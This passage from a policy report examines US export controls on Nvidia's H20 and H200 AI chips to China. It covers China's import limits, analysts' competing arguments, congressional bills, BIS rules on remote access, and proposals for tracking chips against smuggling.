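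Together, these sources made it easier for China to refuse Nvidia's chips. A large company could train models in Malaysia and run them in China on Huawei chips, while the government kept most H200s out.

### Why the government held back purchases

China's official reason was security, and it had some basis. American lawmakers had proposed tracking requirements, and Nvidia had warned investors that the United States might demand mechanisms to disable chips remotely. This fear explains why the August guidance was strictest about government work, but not why China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s. A government worried mainly about tampering should have been stricter about the H200 than the H20, because the required American inspection gives the United States more opportunity to tamper with it.

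Another explanation for China's guidance against the H20 is that American officials gave offense. On July 15, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack," and that it was not selling China even its third-best product. The Financial Times reported in August that some senior Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting and that this had prompted the guidance. The timing fits, but anger at one interview should fade, and the government was still blocking a much better chip more than a year later. Lutnick had also described a real strategy, which a government that wanted to avoid dependence on American chips had reason to resist however he phrased it.

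If the government was bargaining, its restrictions should have tightened before negotiations and eased after concessions. The antitrust finding did come out during US-China trade talks in Madrid, and leaving it preliminary lets China keep it as a threat. The Financial Times had also reported in August 2025 that China wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own chips. But the H200 was a large concession, and no deliveries followed for months. China may have been holding out for something better, such as looser memory controls, but that explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any refusal.

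A desire to protect domestic chipmakers explains more of what happened. The reported measures closely match what a government with this aim would do: reserve state-funded projects for Chinese chips, reject foreign chips that Chinese ones could replace, and admit better chips only in amounts too small to draw customers away from Huawei. Nvidia also told investors that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

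If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s, they would have had nearly twice the computing power of the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in 2026. Importing them freely would have given Chinese AI companies far more computing power, but Huawei would have had to compete for customers against a faster chip with more familiar software. Nvidia reported that it could not pass any of the 25% tariff on to its customers, so price was not an obstacle. Chinese companies wanted the chips and had American permission to buy them, but their own government limited how many they could import.

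## How analysts judged the reversal, and the rules they proposed

The reversal barely changed the balance of computing power because China let in so few H20s. Most analysts judged the reversal in the summer of 2025, before anyone knew it would have so little effect, and compared it with a strategy the Biden administration had set out three years earlier.

### The strategy before 2025

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had long followed a "sliding scale" in key technologies, trying to stay a couple of generations ahead. He no longer thought this was enough for advanced chips. "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible," he said, in remarks that ChinaTalk reprinted in *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. The first limits on AI chips followed in October. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Seismic Shift* that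 they were meant to dramatically slow China's development, if not freeze it.

A policy of keeping the largest possible lead has no natural stopping point, so BIS had to tighten its rules whenever companies got around them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that when BIS set the 2022 limits, it underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips and relied too heavily on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. When BIS revised the limits in October 2023, an analyst at another think tank, CNAS (2023), wrote that the controls would have to remain "a moving target."

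The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended this approach to the whole world by sorting countries into three tiers. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule aimed to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. China was in the bottom tier and could buy no advanced chips. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but in May 2025, under Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

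The July reversal kept the 2023 thresholds, and with them the restrictions on the H100 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but dropped the practice of closing gaps once BIS had found them. Nvidia could again sell the H20 to China, as it had before April, but it now needed licenses and owed the government a payment. The H200 decision five months later went much further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* concludes that the decision "effectively ends" the policy of maintaining the largest possible lead over China, which is hard to dispute because the H200 is so much faster than the H20.

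### Whether the H20 mattered

On July 28, 2025, twenty policy experts asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to restore the ban. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, published their letter. Their first argument, which the Institute for Progress had also made in April, was that inference now drove AI progress and the H20 was good at it. They also expected the Chinese military to use the chips, whoever bought them.

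ChinaTalk added that China's computing power is scattered across many data centers. This hinders training a single large model, which needs thousands of closely linked chips, but it hinders inference much less, because separate sites can answer separate requests. Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected in the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) that the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, particularly in memory.

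David Sacks thought the chip was out of date. The policy writer Anton Leicht made a more careful case for selling it. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, he calls the H20 a chip "for deployment, not development", because a country that could buy only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. He argues that the April ban was the real break with American policy, which had tried to stop China from building frontier AI but not from using AI to grow, and that China would conclude from a ban on inference chips that the United States now opposed its economic progress in general.

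The two sides were partly measuring different things. Chinese companies had about 1.3 million H20s on order in early 2025. In processing speed, those chips equal about 195,000 H100s, a useful but not transformative addition. In memory bandwidth, they equal more than 1.3 million H100s, because the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's.

Leicht's distinction is also less useful for a country that has other chips. If a company moves its chatbot onto H20s, it can use its H100s, smuggled or bought before the ban, for training. Tencent also reportedly trained a large model on H20s. Still, Chinese commentators did not treat the chip as a substitute for better ones. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* cites a report in China's Securities Times that the H100 and H200 were still preferred for heavy training work. The big orders never arrived, so nobody could observe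 how 1.3 million H20s would have affected Chinese AI.

Critics of H20 exports wanted limits that count memory bandwidth as well as processing speed. The April 2025 notice did this for chips matching the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS set the bandwidth limit high enough that the H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review.

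Another proposal would set the limit relative to other chips instead of using fixed numbers. A limit set at a fixed fraction of the best American chip's performance would rise every year without a new rule, much like the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. In August 2025, Moolenaar instead suggested a "rolling technical threshold" that would let Nvidia sell chips no more than slightly better than those Chinese firms could mass-produce. BIS would have to choose which property to compare. The H20 has a slower processor than Huawei's 910C but faster memory, so it would easily pass on speed and might fail on bandwidth. The rules that BIS issued in January and November 2026 still use fixed numbers.

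### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Sacks argued that banning Nvidia would give Huawei the whole Chinese market, and that Huawei could use the revenue to improve its chips and compete abroad. Developers also tend to stay with the chips they already write software for. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argued more broadly that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology.

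Some analysts outside the industry took this seriously. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites work by James Lewis of CSIS on earlier export controls that backfired and eroded some of the United States' technological advantage. It also draws on an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who argued that the right policy depends on whether AI is heading quickly for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or will level off. If a decisive advance is close, computing power now matters much more than future market share. If progress is slower, the harm from losing customers to Huawei for twenty years could outweigh the benefit of a temporary lead. The AI developer Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, supported the April ban on the first assumption, expecting powerful AI perhaps by 2027, and wanted the controls in force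 immediately.

Opponents of the sales replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to fill the market. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that Huawei's total output, measured in computing power, would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia would grow faster than Huawei. That estimate used generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could produce. On these figures, Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips in addition to every chip Huawei made. The Institute for Progress also expected China to keep backing its own chip industry whatever the United States did.

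The institute estimated that if the United States exported no AI chips to China in 2026 and smugglers brought in none, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China, depending on whether Blackwell chips run with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also thought the quantity was what mattered, and cited the institute's estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if nothing stopped it.

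By the rough estimate above, Nvidia had sold at most about 110,000 licensed H200s by late October 2026, around a twentieth of the institute's figure. The American lead in new chips therefore stayed much closer to the no-export estimate, though smuggling reduced that lead by an unknown amount.

China's import limits support part of Sacks's argument, since China would have had less reason to keep the H200 out if it expected Huawei to win customers without help. But the limits also keep his plan from working, because the United States cannot make Chinese companies depend on chips that their government will not let them import.

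Dependence on American technology is a more realistic goal in other countries than in China. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* recommends keeping the controls on China long enough for American chips and software to become established elsewhere, before Chinese chipmakers can compete worldwide.

For those who think a lack of chipmaking machines holds Huawei back more than a lack of money, the obvious rule is to restrict the machines. The MATCH Act would restrict equipment for producing advanced chips made by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner countries would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China to a requirement for American permission.

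The MATCH Act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3, 2026. He had not publicly backed the measures before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of early December, none of the three bills had become law.

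A scandal had strengthened the push for tighter export controls. Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes the calls from both parties that followed. Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and he told the Senate that he had not believed she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

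### Whether Chinese orders displace American ones

The signatories of the July 2025 letter to Lutnick also argued that every H20 made for China used scarce parts and factory capacity that could have gone into chips for Americans. They noted that Blackwell chips, made partly with the same components and in the same facilities, had reportedly sold out until late 2025.

Their most striking figure is that projected demand from American data centers would require 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, a scenario they called unlikely. The figure comes from forecasts of electricity demand. If it is implausible, those forecasts may be too high, and the figure is weak evidence of how many chips Americans will actually fail to get.

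Adamson, Khan and colleagues write in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that sales to China reduce sales elsewhere when world demand exceeds what factories can make. They add that sales to China can also reduce sales elsewhere when Chinese cloud companies use the chips to win customers from American ones, which then need fewer chips.

Nvidia could fairly argue that selling China the H20s it had already built took nothing away from American customers, since most of those chips had no other buyer. That argument is weaker for new production, because ABC News reported in December 2026 that advanced memory, packaging and manufacturing capacity were all struggling to keep up with demand. Making a new H200 for China therefore probably delays another customer's order, though that customer may not be American.

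The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Congress removed it from the 2025 defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the act, and complained that Huang now said he supported it.

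The rule BIS issued in January 2026 kept much of this idea. According to the text in the Federal Register, licensed exports must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips made for them. For each chip model, such as the H200, a company's shipments to China and Macau also cannot exceed half its shipments to users in the United States. BIS can change this cap without asking Congress.

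### Whether controls are for sale

The revenue-share deal worried people who cared little about the H20 itself. The letter's signatories warned that relaxing the ban would confuse allies, encourage China to ask for more, and prompt requests from the 24 other countries that needed licenses for similar chips. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, asked Lutnick what the administration had sought from China in return and what it had received, and set an August 15 deadline for his reply (Shaheen 2025).

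Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called the H20 control a negotiating chip. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025) reported that Lutnick also tied the sales to talks on Chinese rare earths. This defense has some merit, because China could disrupt American factories by withholding rare earths. The United States had to offer something in return, and a chip designed to be weak was a small concession.

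That defense applies to the bargain with China but not to the payment from Nvidia. Rare earths at least benefit national security, but a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

Later events partly support both sides. As the signatories had predicted, another concession followed the H20. In December 2025, weeks after Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed chips at a summit, Trump allowed sales of the H200. But he refused to allow sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China, so some controls remained even after they had become negotiable. Evidence that allies cooperated less is harder to find. The MATCH Act relies on pressure to get the Netherlands and Japan to align with US controls, but the United States was already pressing both countries before the H20 deal.

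Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that both camps put too much weight on chips. It says better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing gray market have already made chips a less reliable bottleneck, and proposes adding other controls, such as limits on the computing power available for training and on access to finished models.

Members of Congress mainly responded by trying to take some of the decision away from the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act, another of the three bills attached to the defense package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would get 30 days to block a license. Congress can object to large arms sales in a similar way, but the president can veto its objection. The fixed ban would therefore probably constrain a determined president more than the 30-day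 review would.

### Rented chips and smuggled chips

These disputes all concern chips exported to China under a license, but Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate cloud access directly, a power many people thought it lacked, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defense package also addresses remote access.

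BIS acted before either bill became law, with a rule that regulates the hardware instead of the cloud service. Since November 19, 2026, anyone in the world who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. BIS counts linked data centers as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among several buildings.

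The rule also applies when a data center that bought its chips for other customers starts renting them to Chinese ones. Centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license, or face "future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about these older arrangements contestable. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

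*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Eighteen months earlier, the Treasury Secretary had been trading one of these export controls for rare earths.

The Chip Security Act, the remaining bill in the defense package, deals with smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. The department could choose among several methods, including audits at the buyer's site and location checks by "ping."

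In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. A slow reply proves little, because networks add delays. The check also shows only where a chip is, so it would not catch a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, but on November 30 it announced that it would require specialist AI cloud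 companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic", and a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The Asia Society sees a benefit beyond enforcement, because the United States would have less reason to restrict chip sales to Abu Dhabi or Singapore if it could confirm that the chips had stayed there.
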